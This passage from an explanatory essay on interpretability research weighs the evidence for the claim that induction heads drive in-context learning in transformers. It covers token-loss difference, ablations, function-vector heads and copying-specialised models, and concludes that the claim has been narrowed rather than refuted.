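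| Coherence | The token-loss difference is about the same in a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one | The measure mainly tracks copying, which may explain this | A measure that separates kinds of in-context learning |
| Experiment | Ablations in small models, and the altered keys | Ablations that protect the other kind of head, and training without a reward for copying | A model with no induction heads at all |
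| Analogy | Large models show the same phase change as small ones | The importance of the two kinds of head changes with size | A way to predict which findings will hold in larger models |

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives the gradient some further support. It compared eight small models and found that those with stronger induction heads tended to gain more from context (a rank correlation of 0.57), but with only eight models this could easily be chance (p = 0.139). In some of the models, removing the single best induction head clearly reduced copying from context. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage, so even in those models the head was not the only component that mattered.

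Checking for coherence could have raised suspicion in 2022. Olsson and colleagues found it strange that the token-loss difference hardly varied with model size, because one would expect larger models to learn more from context. They suggested that large models gain their advantage in the first few tokens, before the 50th. If so, the measure misses much of what makes large models better.

### The viewpoint that would have exposed the weakness first

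Specificity would have exposed the problem earliest, because part of the evidence was already in the 2022 paper. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after the phase change. Most of the changes involved repeated text. The model became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

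They took this to be consistent with induction heads being responsible for most in-context learning, but it is also consistent with the token-loss difference mostly measuring copying. They could have distinguished these explanations by using tokens that an induction head can't predict as a negative control. If the improvement was general, it should have appeared at those tokens too. Şahin and colleagues later calculated the token-loss difference for only those tokens and found no sudden improvement in the ordinary model.

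That check needed only the existing small models. Checking strength would have exposed the problem later, because it required ablating larger models, and those ablations misled researchers until Yin and Steinhardt left the function-vector heads intact. Checking temporality alone would not have exposed it, because copying did improve when the heads formed.

### Refuted or narrowed?

The evidence mostly narrowed the claim. Induction heads still explain how ordinary transformers copy from context, and they still help improve predictions late in a long text. The claim does not extend to few-shot tasks in general, at least for heads that only do induction in models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues had said only that induction heads "might" account for most in-context learning, and had warned that their evidence for large models could be confounded.

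Even the narrower claim depends on the architecture. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a component designed for copying. They copied better than ordinary models but had 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15.

Widening the definition of induction to include heads that only complete abstract patterns would change the broader claim rather than support it. Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis included heads that match similar items as well as identical ones, but they identified induction heads by their ability to copy random tokens and argued that those same heads also did the abstract work. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a finding that function-vector heads largely overlap (r = 0.82) with "symbolic induction" heads, which continue abstract patterns such as ABA. Any of these heads that can't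 copy random tokens would not meet Olsson and colleagues' definition, even if they were found to drive few-shot learning.

The case for function-vector heads includes a strong sufficiency test. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports that adding a function vector to Gemma 2 2B raised accuracy on ABA patterns from 1% to 86% without any examples, while random vectors of the same length left it at 0.5%. Also ablating a set of retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 13%. The function vector can supply the rule, but the model needs other heads to carry it out.

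Researchers are already narrowing this newer claim too. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) finds that some of these heads promote the demonstrated task while others suppress it. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* identifies separate heads for recognising a task and for learning it from the examples. If in-context learning is several abilities, anyone who claims that one kind of head accounts for most of it has to specify which ability they mean.
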